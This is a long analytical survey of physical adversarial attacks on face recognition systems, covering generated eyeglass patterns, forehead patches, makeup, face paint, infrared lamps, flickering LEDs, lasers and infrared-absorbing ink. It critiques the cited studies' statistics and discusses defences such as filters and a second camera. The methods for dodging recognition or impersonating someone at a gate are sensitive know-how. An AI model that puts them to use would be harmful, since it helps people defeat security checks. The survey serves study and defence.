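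The experiment shows that black-box impersonation was possible with frames of the same size as the white-box ones. It doesn't show that the frames were equally inconspicuous, because the paper does not compare their colors and nobody judged how they looked. The researchers also never printed or wore the black-box frames. Each of these had to work on only one photograph, whereas a white-box frame had to work on about 30 and still work after being printed and photographed.

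### A gray patch on the forehead

In more recent attacks, black-box patterns have been worn on real faces. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) computed a patch called GaP from ArcFace's similarity scores, then tested it on FaceNet, a recognizer they had not queried during the search. The attack therefore combines queries with transfer. The patch is a gray rectangle worn on the forehead, with a left-right symmetric pattern of soft blobs, and is meant to hide whoever wears it.

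The search begins with a blank patch. At each step it tries 32 random blobs and keeps the one that most reduces the similarity between the wearer and their own photographs. The abstract reports about 10,000 queries in total, while the main text reports about 20,000. Both figures may be too low, because the paper defines a query as two images sent and one score returned, but its formula for judging a blob adds four such scores.

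Even the lower figure, 10,000 queries, is a lot for an online service. That many would take more than eight hours at 20 requests a minute, the limit the paper cites for free users of Microsoft's Azure Face, and just under an hour at three a second, the starting rate it cites for paid Face++ plans. In front of a door camera, 10,000 attempts at ten seconds each would take more than a day, and anyone nearby would notice. Attackers can avoid this by querying their own recognizer and relying on the attack to transfer to the target, as GaP does.

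In digital tests on LFW, the patch was much more effective against ArcFace than other ways of covering the forehead. The difference was smaller against FaceNet.

| Forehead covering | ArcFace | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gray rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Piece of another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| GaP | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

Much of GaP's success against FaceNet came from FaceNet's sensitivity to changes in the forehead area rather than from transfer of the computed pattern, since another person's forehead with no computed pattern achieved 68.2%. The computed pattern added about 18 percentage points on FaceNet and 41 on SphereFace.

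Ten people also wore the printed patch while walking toward a camera and moving their heads by up to 15 degrees. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames, depending on the lighting and the face database, and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. The paper gives no comparable figures for the same people wearing plain patches. Given the digital results, a plain patch or printed skin might also have fooled FaceNet in many frames.

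Restricting the attack to a plainer pattern made it more successful. When Kaznacheev and colleagues allowed colors, the success rate against ArcFace fell from 80.7% to 70.1%, and when they allowed the two halves to differ, it fell to 65.4%. Every gray patch is also a possible color patch, so the best color patch can't be worse than the best gray one. The success rate fell because the search had more values to explore with the same number of queries, as the linear estimate would suggest.

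The patch was still conspicuous. The paper doesn't give its dimensions, but it reports that the researchers could remove the top with little loss of effect, and that a narrow band in the lower middle kept most of the effect. Removing the lower edge, just above the eyebrows, almost eliminated the effect. An attacker could therefore use a smaller patch but couldn't move it up under a fringe or a hat. The researchers suggest that trimming would make the patch less obtrusive, but they also call it "visually conspicuous" and expect that observers would notice it in many security settings, though they didn't ask any observers.

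Attackers can also improve transfer by restricting the search to shapes that resemble faces. Wei and colleagues' survey describes AT3D, an attack that produces a 3D-printed piece for the attacker to wear on the face. Its search adjusts the coefficients of a general model of face shape and texture instead of each point on the surface, which makes it faster and improves transfer to unknown recognizers. According to *Adversarial Camouflage*, AT3D can also get past anti-spoofing. However, the printed piece would be easy to notice at a passport desk. Wei and colleagues still consider transfer to unknown commercial systems without any queries a central challenge for wearable attacks.

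Limited knowledge of the recognizer doesn't always make an attack more visible. Kaznacheev and colleagues compare their patch with an earlier attack, Adversarial Sticker, which searches only for the position and rotation of an everyday sticker, without changing its design. They cite a success rate of 76.3% for it against FaceNet on LFW. The sticker looks the same however little the attacker knows, but a poor search makes the attack less likely to work or puts the sticker in a stranger place on the face.

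## Perturbations that look ordinary: eyeglasses, makeup and facial features

An attacker who designs a pattern has many more options than one who only moves an everyday sticker around the face, but most of the patterns that work look strange. The attacker therefore has to guide the search toward patterns that people would accept, and limiting the size of the change doesn't do that.

In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) worked on making adversarial eyeglasses inconspicuous. They first tried simple rules. One method started with glasses in a single color and gradually adjusted the color until the recognizer erred. Another used an evolutionary algorithm to produce symmetric or repetitive patterns. These methods had limited success or failed, and real glasses aren't always symmetric. The researchers had no formula for inconspicuousness,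 so they used thousands of examples of real glasses.

### Training a generator on real glasses

The researchers ran 430 image searches for glasses of different colors, styles and brands. Of the 26,520 results, they kept 8,340 that showed glasses on a white background without a model. They used software to transfer the colors and texture of each pair onto one fixed outline. Because the process is partly random, they ran it twice per picture, which gave 16,680 training images. They also replaced colors that their printer couldn't reproduce with the nearest ones it could.

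The method, called adversarial generative nets (AGNs), uses three neural networks. The generator G turns a list z of 25 random numbers into a picture of glasses. The discriminator D gives a picture of glasses a score between 0 and 1, which should be high for real designs and low for generated ones. The third network is the recognizer F, whose parameters never change.

In the first stage, the researchers trained only the generator and the discriminator. Each training step for D adjusts its parameters to increase

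Σ lg D(y) + Σ lg(1 − D(G(z)))

where y runs over real designs. This sum is high when D tells the two kinds apart. Each step for G adjusts its parameters to decrease

R = Σ lg(1 − D(G(z)))

which falls when D gives generated glasses high scores. As D gets better at finding flaws, G has to produce more realistic glasses. After 200 passes through the training images, the generator could produce realistic glasses that had no particular effect on a recognizer.

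The second stage brings in the recognizer. The software adds the generated glasses to photographs x of the wearer, and G now has to minimize

R − κ · Σ E(x + G(z))

Here E measures how close the recognizer is to the error the attacker wants. For dodging, E is the total probability the recognizer gives to everyone else minus the probability p it gives to the wearer. The probabilities add up to 1, so E = 1 − 2p. For impersonation, E = 2p − 1, where p is the probability it gives to the target.

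Each training step for the generator combines two gradients with respect to the pixels of the glasses. One comes from the discriminator, D, and points toward glasses that look more real. The other comes from the face recognizer, F, and points toward recognition errors. Computing the gradient from F requires white-box access. The software shrinks the longer gradient to the length of the shorter one and takes a weighted average, with weight κ on realism and 1 − κ on error. (The published formula attaches κ to the error term instead, but the researchers' explanation of κ matches the weighting described here.) The researchers set κ to 0.25, which they found gave the best compromise between success, inconspicuousness and running time.

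Suppose the realism gradient has a length of 0.2 and the error gradient a length of 5. If the software applied the weights without equalizing the lengths, the error gradient would contribute 3.75 and the realism gradient 0.05, so realism would hardly matter. With both lengths set to 0.2, the contributions are 0.15 and 0.05. If the gradients point in opposite directions, the generator still moves toward error. If they are at right angles, it can improve on both.

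A weight of 0.25 therefore doesn't protect the appearance of the glasses when the two aims conflict. Much of the protection comes from starting the second stage with a generator that already makes realistic glasses and ending training as soon as it fools the recognizer. The researchers also limited this stage to one pass through the images, because longer runs produced conspicuous glasses.

Later attacks have adopted similar methods. The notation in Wang and colleagues' survey of physical attacks includes a generator, a discriminator, and penalties based on style, SSIM and LPIPS.

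### Wearing the generated glasses

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2017) first released this work as *Adversarial Generative Nets*. In that version, three of the researchers attacked four recognizers with full knowledge of each. Two were based on VGG-Face and two on OpenFace, a much smaller network. In each pair, one was trained to recognize 10 people and the other 143. The three researchers printed the patterns on glossy paper and attached them to 3D-printed eyeglass frames, which they wore.

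On average, the wearers dodged recognition in 96.5% of video frames, compared with 66.57% when they used patterns from the 2016 method. Impersonation succeeded in 69.7% of frames, compared with 30.66% with the older patterns. The impersonation comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because wearers who failed to impersonate one target moved on to another randomly chosen target, and the average covers only the final target in each case. The three wearers tried 22 targets to get 12 results, including a 3% success rate at passing for the actor Daniel Radcliffe. With a threshold for accepting a match, three of the 12 success rates fell to zero.

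Unlike the 2016 experiments, this work also compares the attack glasses with ordinary ones. When the researchers digitally added glasses from the first-stage generator to photographs, the larger VGG-based recognizer misidentified the wearer 26.87% of the time, although those glasses were not designed to deceive it. After the researchers retrained the recognizers on faces with glasses, wearers of ordinary glasses dodged the VGG-based recognizers in 3% to 5% of attempts and the OpenFace ones in 14% to 22%, and they almost never impersonated someone else successfully. The high success rates of the attack glasses therefore came mostly from their patterns.

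### What 301 people thought of the glasses

For the journal version, Sharif and colleagues recruited 301 people in the United States through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. They told participants they were developing an algorithm for designing eyeglass patterns. Each participant saw 15 real and 15 attack designs in random order and marked each design as real or generated by an algorithm.

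The last column of the table converts the ratings into a human detection rate, which is the share of correct answers they would produce on an even mix of real designs and the given kind of attack glasses. Guessing would give 50%.

| Glasses | Marked as real | Human detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real designs | 61% | – |
| AGN, digital attacks | 49% | 56% |
| AGN, physical attacks | 45% | 58% |
| AGN, also evading an attack detector | 43% | 59% |
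| AGN, made to work for many wearers | 38% | 61.5% |
| 2016 method, physical attacks | 34% | 63.5% |
| 2016 method, digital attacks | 31% | 65% |
| 2016 method, digital, with a cap on pixel changes | 30% | 65.5% |

People were therefore only slightly better than chance at spotting generated glasses. A detection rate of 56% is what they would get by recognizing 12% of the designs and guessing on the rest. For the digital glasses of the 2016 method, the figure equivalent to the 12% is 30%. Capping the size of the pixel changes did not make those glasses look more real, which is direct evidence that keeping a change small and making it look ordinary are different goals.

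The rates are approximate because people judged the real designs alongside different kinds of attack glasses, and they doubted real designs more when the attack glasses looked convincing. Overall, people marked 61% of real designs and 47% of AGN glasses as real. The odds ratio between the two was 1.71. The paper says this means real designs were 1.71 times as likely as AGN glasses to be marked as real, but the percentages give a ratio of only 1.3.

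The study mainly tested the coloring of the glasses. All the pictures were flat images with the same outline, and nobody was wearing the glasses. Software had stretched the texture of even the "real" designs onto that outline, which may be why people rejected 39% of them. This could have made the attack glasses harder to pick out than they would be in a shop. Participants also judged whether the designs were real, which is different from whether the glasses would attract a guard's attention. A guard could think a computer designed a pair of glasses and still see nothing suspicious about them, or notice a garish pair that really came from a shop.

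### The best 30 percent

In the first version, which used a separate study of 353 people, Sharif and colleagues made the stronger-sounding claim that the most inconspicuous 30% of generated glasses were as inconspicuous as the top 50% of real ones. In the journal version, the figure is 26% for glasses designed for digital attacks and 14%, up from 10% in the first version, for those designed for physical attacks.

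In both versions, people marked these top groups as real at least 60% of the time. About half of the real designs reached that level, compared with a quarter of the digital attack glasses and a seventh of the physical ones. This is a respectable result, but it doesn't mean generated glasses usually pass for real. If the best 26% of digital glasses scored 60% or more and the average was 49%, the other 74% averaged about 45% at most.

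Selecting the pairs with the best ratings also favors pairs that rated well by chance. Suppose every generated pair had the same 49% chance of passing as real each time someone judged it. With ten judgments per pair, about 35% of the pairs would still score 60% or higher, and with 50 judgments, about 8% would. The paper doesn't give the number of judgments per pair, so it is hard to tell how much of the 26% reflects better designs. Having a second group of people rate only the selected pairs would have settled this. The same problem affects the real designs, but it matters less to the comparison because half of them qualified.

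A real attacker could use a trained generator to produce many designs and throw away the ugly ones, but the glasses also need to work. For the physical tests in the first version, the researchers sampled 48 designs from each generator, kept the 12 that were most effective in digital images, and printed some of those until an attack succeeded. There is no evidence that the most effective designs were also the most realistic.

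Sharing glasses between wearers made both aims harder to meet. When the researchers trained one generator on many people at once, the patterns no longer looked like real glasses. They then grouped similar faces in clusters of ten and trained a separate generator for each cluster, which produced glasses they thought looked better. Ten pairs from generators trained on 100 people let more than 90% of people outside that group dodge the two larger recognizers in digital images. But participants marked only 38% of these shared designs as real.

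### When the recognizer is a different one

AGNs compute glasses for one known recognizer. The researchers did not design the attacks to transfer, but they tested whether successful dodging attacks also worked on the other type of network. The last column shows how often ordinary glasses, added digitally, dodged the tested network.

| Computed for | Tested on | Digital | Worn, first version | Worn, journal version | Ordinary glasses |
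|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 10 people | OpenFace, 10 people | 63.33% | 17.97% | 43.84% | 14% |
| VGG, 143 people | OpenFace, 143 people | 88.33% | 7.23% | 51.78% | 22% |
| OpenFace, 10 people | VGG, 10 people | 10.00% | 0% | 27.77% | 3% |
| OpenFace, 143 people | VGG, 143 people | 11.67% | 0% | 19.86% | 5% |

The two versions of the paper support different conclusions about whether attacks using worn glasses transfer between networks. In the first, Sharif and colleagues wrote that physical dodging attacks do not transfer well. In the journal version, between a fifth and a half of the successful frames also fooled the other network. The later analysis accounts for lighting, and the new images may have been harder to recognize in general, but the researchers don't explain the difference. Attacks transferred better to the OpenFace networks, which also made more mistakes with ordinary glasses.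 The larger OpenFace network recognized only 86% of ordinary test photographs. The researchers reported no transfer results for impersonation.

### Makeup and natural features

Glasses are easy to remove, which is a drawback for an attacker. By the end of 2017, Sharif and colleagues had taken steps to notify the US Transportation Security Administration of their findings and to suggest that travelers remove glasses, hats and possibly jewelry before face recognition. An officer can't as easily ask someone to remove a beard or eye shadow.

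*Adv-Makeup* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) computes eye shadow that lets the wearer impersonate someone else. A generator draws the makeup around the eyes, and a blending step matches it to the surrounding skin. The attacker doesn't need to know the target recognizer, because training on several known recognizers keeps the pattern from depending too closely on any one of them. The eye shadow is visible, so "inconspicuous" would be more accurate than the title's "imperceptible". The evidence that it looks natural is mainly example images. The paper covers both digital and physical attacks, although *Adversarial Camouflage* says that adversarial makeup in general has proven challenging to get working in the real world.

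A beard or a scar may look even more natural. In *Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?*, Saha and Sim (2022) imagine a building where a face recognition system controls the door and a guard stands beside it. The attacker doesn't know the system's internals but can submit images and see the best match and its score.

The researchers first took 48 pictures of one attacker, covering every combination of three kinds of facial hair, four kinds of mark (including none), two expressions, and glasses on or off. They then trained software on these pictures to draw the attacker's face from seven numbers: two for facial hair, three for marks, one for expression and one for glasses. A standard gradient-free search method adjusted the seven numbers until the recognizer accepted the drawn face or the attempt failed.

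Saha and Sim tested three attackers on three recognizers, including the commercial service Face++. The attackers tried either to match anyone enrolled in the system or to impersonate one chosen person. About 21.8% of attempts succeeded, but this figure combines the two goals. Matching anyone is much easier, and those attempts succeeded more often when more people were enrolled. Impersonation worked when the attacker already resembled the target, but failed for the tested targets of a different gender or race. Saha and Sim don't report how often randomly chosen beards and scars would have succeeded, so it is unclear how much searching for effective ones helped.

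Attackers who were enrolled in the system themselves could not dodge recognition at all. Dodging is usually easier than impersonation, but the opposite result makes sense for natural features. The software doesn't change the part of the image that carries the person's identity, so a mustache may bring a face closer to a similar-looking stranger without moving it far from the wearer's own photographs.

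The 21.8% comes from synthesized images. For real faces, the paper only shows examples. A man who painted on scars and a mustache passed for his target, and a woman wearing makeup matched somebody else in the system. Neither had fooled it with a bare face. The guard in the scenario was imaginary. Saha and Sim tried to keep the faces realistic by limiting how far each of the seven numbers could change, and they judged the results themselves. A mustache that looks convincing in a synthesized image may look less convincing when drawn on skin.

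*Adversarial Camouflage*, the 2026 study in which painters decorated the faces of 20 people, has a much better physical test but does less to make the attack look ordinary. Its patterns are stripes or chevrons, defined by their width, angle and colors. The attacker computes them with the gradients of known recognizers and hopes they transfer to unknown ones. The same pattern is meant to work on any face, whereas ImU, a makeup attack, needs a new search for each wearer. Painting a pattern took five to ten minutes.

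The researchers measured how often ten recognizers correctly matched photographs of the same person.

| Face paint | Average of ten recognizers | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Random pattern | 94.9% | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| Computed stripes, limited colors | 82.8% | 62.1% | 96.8% |
| Computed chevrons, any color | 80.2% | 48.7% | 97.2% |

The random pattern accounts for about 5 percentage points of the drop, and computing the pattern adds about another 12 to 15. In an earlier simulation, the researchers used an image generator to paint the same chevrons onto photographs, and recognition fell to 26.2%. The simulation therefore greatly overestimated the pattern's effect on real faces. Several participants also said they couldn't unlock their phones while wearing the paint, but the paper gives no count.

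Nobody rated how the painted faces looked. The paper recommends the patterns for protests and parades, where face paint is common, and suggests that limited-color versions could suit military uses that require an inconspicuous appearance. It also acknowledges that covering the face would usually be a simpler and more effective way to stay anonymous.

### What access to the recognizer contributed

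The AGN glasses looked ordinary because the generator learned to copy real designs, which an attacker can collect without knowing anything about the recognizer. The 2016 attack also used glasses and had the same access to the recognizer, but participants marked only 31% of its digital glasses as real, compared with 49% for AGNs.

Access to the recognizer made it possible to turn ordinary-looking glasses into effective ones while keeping some of their realism. Realism was about 12 percentage points lower than for real designs in digital attacks and 16 points lower in physical ones. Some of that gap may come from the generator's ordinary flaws rather than the attack. The study can't separate the two because participants never rated glasses from the first-stage generator, which had no adversarial purpose.

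Harder attacks produced less realistic glasses. People marked glasses as real less often when the glasses had to evade a detector or work for many wearers. In the first version, they marked 49% of physical glasses for the VGG networks as real, but only 37% of those for OpenFace, which was harder to fool. Searching without gradients would also make the attack harder, so the glasses would probably look less real. Sharif and colleagues suggested that an attacker could estimate the gradients from queries, but didn't try this, and their user study included no glasses from black-box attacks.

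An attacker who relies on transfer wears the same glasses as a white-box attacker, so not knowing the target model lowers the success rate without changing how the glasses look. To raise it again, the attacker might accept a stranger design. Saha and Sim found a similar trade-off without access to the model's internals. When they removed the limits on the seven numbers, more attacks succeeded, but some of the faces no longer looked realistic.

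With face paint, the rules for color and width largely determine how the pattern looks before the search uses any gradients. Access to a network also didn't reliably make the paint more effective against it. The researchers computed the chevrons using a recognizer called TransFace, which still matched 90.7% of the painted photographs correctly. A version of FaceNet not used in the computation matched only 48.7% correctly.

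## Perturbations the camera sees and people do not: infrared, fast flicker and lasers

Face paint and printed glasses look much the same to a person as to a camera, so an attacker who uses them has to pass the pattern off as something ordinary. Other attacks change what the camera records but barely change what people see, using infrared light, flicker too fast to notice, or ink that looks transparent. Researchers base their claims that these attacks are invisible or imperceptible mostly on how eyes and cameras work.

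### Where eyes and cameras differ

A color camera measures red, green and blue light with three types of sensor element. All three also respond to near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red end of human vision. According to *Invisible Mask*, the blue elements respond most strongly and the green ones least, so an infrared spot on someone's cheek looks light purple in the picture.

Some recognizers use only near-infrared images. Their cameras shine infrared light on the face and record the reflection, so the recognizers work in the dark and are less sensitive to makeup. But a transparent ink that absorbs infrared leaves a dark patch in the image.

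Eyes and cameras also differ in timing. Many cameras expose a picture row by row, starting each row slightly later than the one before. If a lamp switches on and off fast enough, people see a steady light, but some rows catch the lamp while it is off and come out dark. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation*, express this as a factor that multiplies the normal brightness of row i:

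R_i = k ∫ L(t) dt, from t_i to t_i + e

Here L(t) is the lamp's brightness at time t, the exposure of row i starts at t_i and lasts e, and k is a constant. Suppose the lamp is on for half of each cycle. With an exposure of a quarter of a cycle, some rows get no light and come out black. With an exposure of five and a half cycles, every row gets between five and six half-cycles of light, so the darkest rows are 83% as bright as the brightest. With an exposure of exactly five cycles, the stripes disappear. The attack therefore needs a camera with a short exposure. In the tests by Fang and colleagues, each row's exposure lasted less than half a cycle.

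### Infrared light and knowledge of the recognizer

*Invisible Mask* describes a white-box attack on the recognizer FaceNet in which small infrared lamps on a cap cast spots of light on the wearer's face. The search adjusts the position, size and brightness of five spots, plus their overall strength, to bring the wearer's embedding closer to the target's. It adjusts 21 numbers in total, compared with about 9,800 color values for the 2016 eyeglass frames.

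One experimenter tried to impersonate four people and matched all of them. Two faces counted as a match if the distance between their FaceNet embeddings was below 1.242, and the researchers picked the targets at random from people whose distance to the experimenter was already below 1.4. For each target, the experimenter had up to ten minutes to adjust the lamps while software displayed the current distance. One of the four attempts ended at 1.235, just below the threshold.

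The researchers also simulated the attack with three people as attackers and a large public collection of faces as targets. They grouped the targets by their initial distance from the attacker, as measured by the recognizer. The attack worked on 73% to 76% of targets at a distance of up to 1.4, on 47% to 48% of those between 1.4 and 1.55, and on 14% to 19% of those between 1.55 and 1.7. The researchers left out anyone farther away. The abstract's success rate of "over 70%" therefore applies only to targets whom the recognizer already scored as fairly similar to the attacker.

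The reported 100% success rate for dodging comes from a five-second video in which the software found no face in any frame. The attack hid the face from the detector, which required only enough light and no knowledge of the recognizer.

Knowing the recognizer's parameters may not matter much for impersonation either. With only 21 numbers to adjust, an attacker who can submit images and see the resulting distances could estimate the gradient with 22 queries per step, or 4,400 for a 200-step search. *Invisible Mask* proposed a similar black-box version of its attack but did not test it.

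*The Invisible Polyjuice Potion* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence of what an attacker gains from knowing the recognizer. In its attack, called Agile, a small laser in a pair of glasses shines into the camera. The lens turns the beam into a bright dot surrounded by rings, which blurs the picture and makes parts of it redder. A weak beam may make the recognizer take the wearer for someone else, a stronger one may keep it from recognizing the wearer (dodging), and a still stronger one stops the detector from finding a face. Some gates open only after detecting a face and checking that the person isn't on a blocklist, so an attacker there needs dodging rather than a beam that prevents detection.

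The researchers first tried the laser without any guidance. Five people attempted to dodge FaceNet at 190 strengths, and on average only 18 of these worked. Fifteen people then tried to impersonate five randomly chosen targets at all 190 strengths. Only 45 of the 14,250 combinations succeeded, all against three of the five targets. Matching anyone at all was much easier. In a test with 1,000 enrolled people, all 15 attackers passed for at least one of them.

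A white-box attacker can do most of this work beforehand. Software adds a simulated laser pattern to the attacker's photograph, computes the embedding, and compares it with those of the enrolled people. It then lists promising pairs of attacker and target, with a narrow range of laser strengths to try. Wang and colleagues give the example of an 80% success rate within about eight seconds. This figure isn't directly comparable with the unguided one, because the unguided attackers could not choose favorable targets. The glasses and the laser are the same in both cases, so knowing the recognizer doesn't make the attacker any less visible.

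There may still be an indirect benefit, because the unguided impersonation attempts took nearly five minutes on average. Someone who stands in front of a gate for that long is likely to attract attention, whatever the laser looks like. If they try settings one by one in view of the camera, they also risk being recognized before finding one that works.

Wang and colleagues also tested a gray-box attacker, who knows which faces the system has enrolled but not its networks, and a black-box attacker, who knows neither. According to the abstract, tests of both kinds on commercial recognizers confirmed that the attack was effective, but it gives no success rates for these tests.

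### Black-box flicker and ink

Fang and colleagues' flickering lamp is a black-box attack. It tries stripes of different widths, spacings and angles, using only the detector's output and the recognizer's reported distances between faces. They tested it on three volunteers with one phone camera, held 18 to 28 centimeters from the face.

In one version, wide stripes hide parts of the face from the detector. At all six flicker rates tested, two of the three detectors failed on every image and the third failed on at least 92%. Since every rate worked, an attacker would have needed almost no feedback from the detector.

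Fang and colleagues call the other version dodging, but they measured whether the recognizer matched two different people when stripes covered both faces. At the slower of two flicker rates, all three recognizers matched them every time. At the faster rate, FaceNet still matched them every time, but ArcFace did so in only 69% of cases. To use this at a real door, the attacker would have to control the lamp both when the other person enrolled and when the attacker arrived. The attacker also can't choose whom to impersonate.

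Ink provides a more useful comparison between white-box and black-box attacks. In 2023, Cohen and Sharif designed accessories to fool near-infrared recognizers, which some had thought more secure because infrared images contain less varied information. Xie, Wen and colleagues used printed glasses from that work as a benchmark for their own attack, which uses transparent, infrared-absorbing ink (*Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, 2025).

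The ink attack places four patches on the face, avoiding the eyes and mouth, and searches for the best shapes and positions. It starts with 40 random designs. In each round, it combines and varies the designs and keeps the more effective ones, for up to 200 rounds and roughly 8,000 designs in total. The search needs only the recognizer's scores for each identity. The table shows average success rates in digital tests on four recognizers and three sets of faces, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

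| Attack | Knowledge of the target recognizer | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed glasses | White-box | 91% | 67% |
| Infrared-absorbing ink | Black-box, with scores | 79% | 52% |
| Printed glasses computed for another recognizer | Black-box, without queries | 38% | 19% |

(The paper gives 65.45% for dodging with ink, but that is the average of the dodging and impersonation results.)

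The black-box ink was less successful than the white-box glasses overall, although on one of the three sets of faces it was better at impersonation against all four recognizers. Xie and colleagues describe the glasses as conspicuous in ordinary light, whereas the ink is meant to be transparent. The attacker with less knowledge of the recognizer therefore has the less visible attack here, but because one attack uses ink and the other uses glasses, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that knowledge.

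The ink also worked on real faces, though the results varied widely between recognizers. Volunteers changed pose during a video of about 350 frames. The paper doesn't give the number of volunteers.

| Recognizer | Ink in computed places | Ink in random places | Printed glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeSt | 95% | 91% | 100% |
| LightCNN | 83% | 29% | 55% |
| LightCNN-DVG | 80% | 14% | 23% |
| LightCNN-Rob | 71% | 50% | 79% |

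Almost any ink worked against ResNeSt, so the high success rate on that model is weak evidence that the search helped. Against LightCNN-DVG, the search accounted for most of the success. Average success rates were 82% for computed ink, 46% for random ink and 64% for the glasses.

Much of the computed ink's success depended on predicting how it would appear on camera. The researchers simulated how infrared light reflects from skin instead of blackening the pixels under the ink. Without this simulation, the average success rate fell to about 45%, roughly the same as for randomly placed ink. Predicting the ink's appearance therefore mattered as much as having the recognizer's scores, and an attacker can learn how skin reflects infrared light without access to the recognizer.

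In *Omni-Angle Assault*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) present UVHat, a black-box attack that uses ultraviolet lamps on a hat and that they also describe as invisible.

In all these attacks, the light or ink looks the same to a bystander whether the attacker computed its settings from the recognizer's parameters (white-box) or found them through queries (black-box). Knowledge of the recognizer mainly affects how often the attack works, how long it takes and whom the attacker can impersonate. A poor search could still reveal the attack indirectly, for example by requiring more ink or a larger lamp.

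### The evidence for invisibility

Fang and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and *Invisible Mask* did not test whether people noticed their attacks. The claim for Agile also rests on the limits of human vision. The arguments from optics are reasonable, but they address only whether people can see the light or the ink. A bystander also sees the equipment, and a guard may see the camera's picture.

| Attack | Basis for the claim | What people nearby might notice | What the camera records |
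|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared lamps on a cap | Infrared is outside human vision | Small lenses under the peak, perhaps wires | Purple spots on the face |
| Flickering lamp | The flicker is faster than a published limit | Stripes in pictures on their own phones | Dark stripes |
| Laser in glasses | Infrared is outside human vision | The laser on the frame | A bright dot, rings and blur |
| Infrared-absorbing ink | Photographs in ordinary light | Perhaps a slight sheen or an edge | Dark patches on the face |

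*Invisible Mask* shows a photograph of the cap and argues that the lenses are tiny and nearly transparent. The researchers estimated that the infrared light on the face was about 50% stronger than sunlight, which would have made a larger test hard to justify. They did not recruit many volunteers, and the experimenter rested five minutes after every minute of exposure. A wearer who has to squint or take breaks may look unusual, even if the light is invisible.

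Human sensitivity to light also fades gradually at the edges of the visible range. Many infrared security lamps glow faintly red when viewed directly in the dark. Wang and colleagues name two lasers as suitable for Agile, one of which emits light within the range their paper gives for human vision. Their unguided dodging test used the other laser. People may notice ultraviolet light indirectly, because many white fabrics glow under it.

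Fang and colleagues take their limit for flicker from a 1991 study of the retina's electrical response to screens and lamps, and their lamp flickered well above that limit. However, people who move their eyes quickly past a flickering light can sometimes see a row of separate images, even when the light looks steady to a fixed gaze. Observers in the room might therefore have noticed the flicker, and testing this with a few dozen people would have been cheap and safe.

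The need to stay invisible also limits the flicker attack. Wider stripes hide more of the face, but they require the lamp to stay off for longer. Fang and colleagues rejected stripes wide enough to cover the whole face because people would have seen the flicker.

Xie and colleagues support their claim with photographs of inked faces in ordinary light, but a photograph can hide a slight shine or change in skin texture that someone at arm's length would see as the wearer turned their head. The ink also stays on the skin, so an officer with an infrared camera could find it afterward, while someone wearing a lamp can switch it off.

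Researchers sometimes disagree about how stealthy these attacks are. Fang and colleagues rated the infrared cap "medium" for inconspicuousness and their own lamp "high", while Wang and colleagues listed the cap as stealthy. These ratings are the opinions of researchers who had developed competing attacks.

All of these attacks are visible on a monitor and in recorded footage, because the purple spots, stripes and dark patches have to appear in the picture to affect the recognizer. A guard who sees them might blame a faulty lamp or a dirty lens, which makes the attack deniable, at least the first time. Xie and colleagues restricted the shape of the patches so that the distortions would look like camera errors.

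### Filters, shutters and a second camera

An attack that relies on a camera detecting what people cannot see fails if the camera stops detecting it. An infrared filter in front of the sensor blocks most of the light that the infrared cap relies on. In 2018, *Invisible Mask* dismissed this defense, arguing that surveillance cameras need infrared at night and that filters would make ordinary cameras too expensive. Every phone and laptop camera the researchers tried responded to infrared. Five years later, however, Fang and colleagues wrote that filters could easily remove such perturbations.

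Which view is right depends on the camera. Many security cameras move their infrared-blocking filter aside after dark, so an infrared attack that fails during the day could work at night. Yuan, Han and colleagues (2025) also write in *The Fluorescent Veil*, a study of attacks on traffic sign recognition, that defenders can easily block invisible light, although the first author had worked on UVHat.

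Software can help where a filter isn't practical. *Invisible Mask* used a program that found the infrared spots in a picture to help the experimenter position them, and the paper suggests that defenders could use the same method to flag suspicious images. Newer face detectors may also cope better with infrared. Wang and colleagues ran two modern detectors on pictures from a paper on Privacy Visor, an older pair of glasses with infrared lamps that hid the wearer's face from detectors, and both found the faces. They tested only a few pictures, so the glasses might still work in other conditions.

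An infrared filter doesn't block the light from a flickering lamp, because that light is visible. A longer exposure weakens the stripes but blurs moving faces. A sensor that exposes all its rows at once would not record stripes, though some pictures might come out darker than others.

Fang and colleagues tried removing the stripes with software that filters out patterns repeating at certain intervals. When the stripes were narrow enough, two of the three detectors found the face again in at least 93% of images, and the third in 27% to 67%. The software had no effect on the widest stripes, and it corrected only 13% to 52% of the false matches between different people. Using a neural network to fill in the damaged parts of the picture did not help much.

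A near-infrared recognizer can't filter out infrared, because it relies on that light to image the face. Xie and colleagues tested their ink only with cameras that use one band of infrared, and they warn that the ink may work differently in other bands. A defender could add an ordinary color camera. If the ink is invisible to people, it should barely show in the color image, and a recognizer that uses that image would receive an almost unaltered face.

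## How much stealth knowledge of the model buys

Knowing the recognizer's parameters doesn't change how visible infrared light or transparent ink is to a bystander. With glasses, stickers and makeup, that knowledge could help the attacker find a pattern that draws less attention. To measure how much less, researchers would have to compare white-box and black-box attacks that fool the recognizer equally often, but they rarely make this comparison.

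### Equal success on the same carrier

The white-box stealth advantage is the fall in human detection rate that knowledge of the internals brings, at equal success rate and with the same kind of carrier:

A(s) = H_black(s) − H_white(s)

Here s is the success rate, and H_white(s) and H_black(s) are the rates at which people detect white-box and black-box attacks that reach that success rate. Suppose white-box and black-box glasses both fool the recognizer in 80% of attempts, and observers correctly classify 58% of designs in a test with the white-box glasses and 65% in a test with the black-box ones. The advantage at 80% success is then 65 − 58 = 7 percentage points.

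Knowing the model gives an attacker no stealth advantage if nobody can spot either the white-box or the black-box attack, or if everybody spots both. The advantage can vary with the attacks' success rate.

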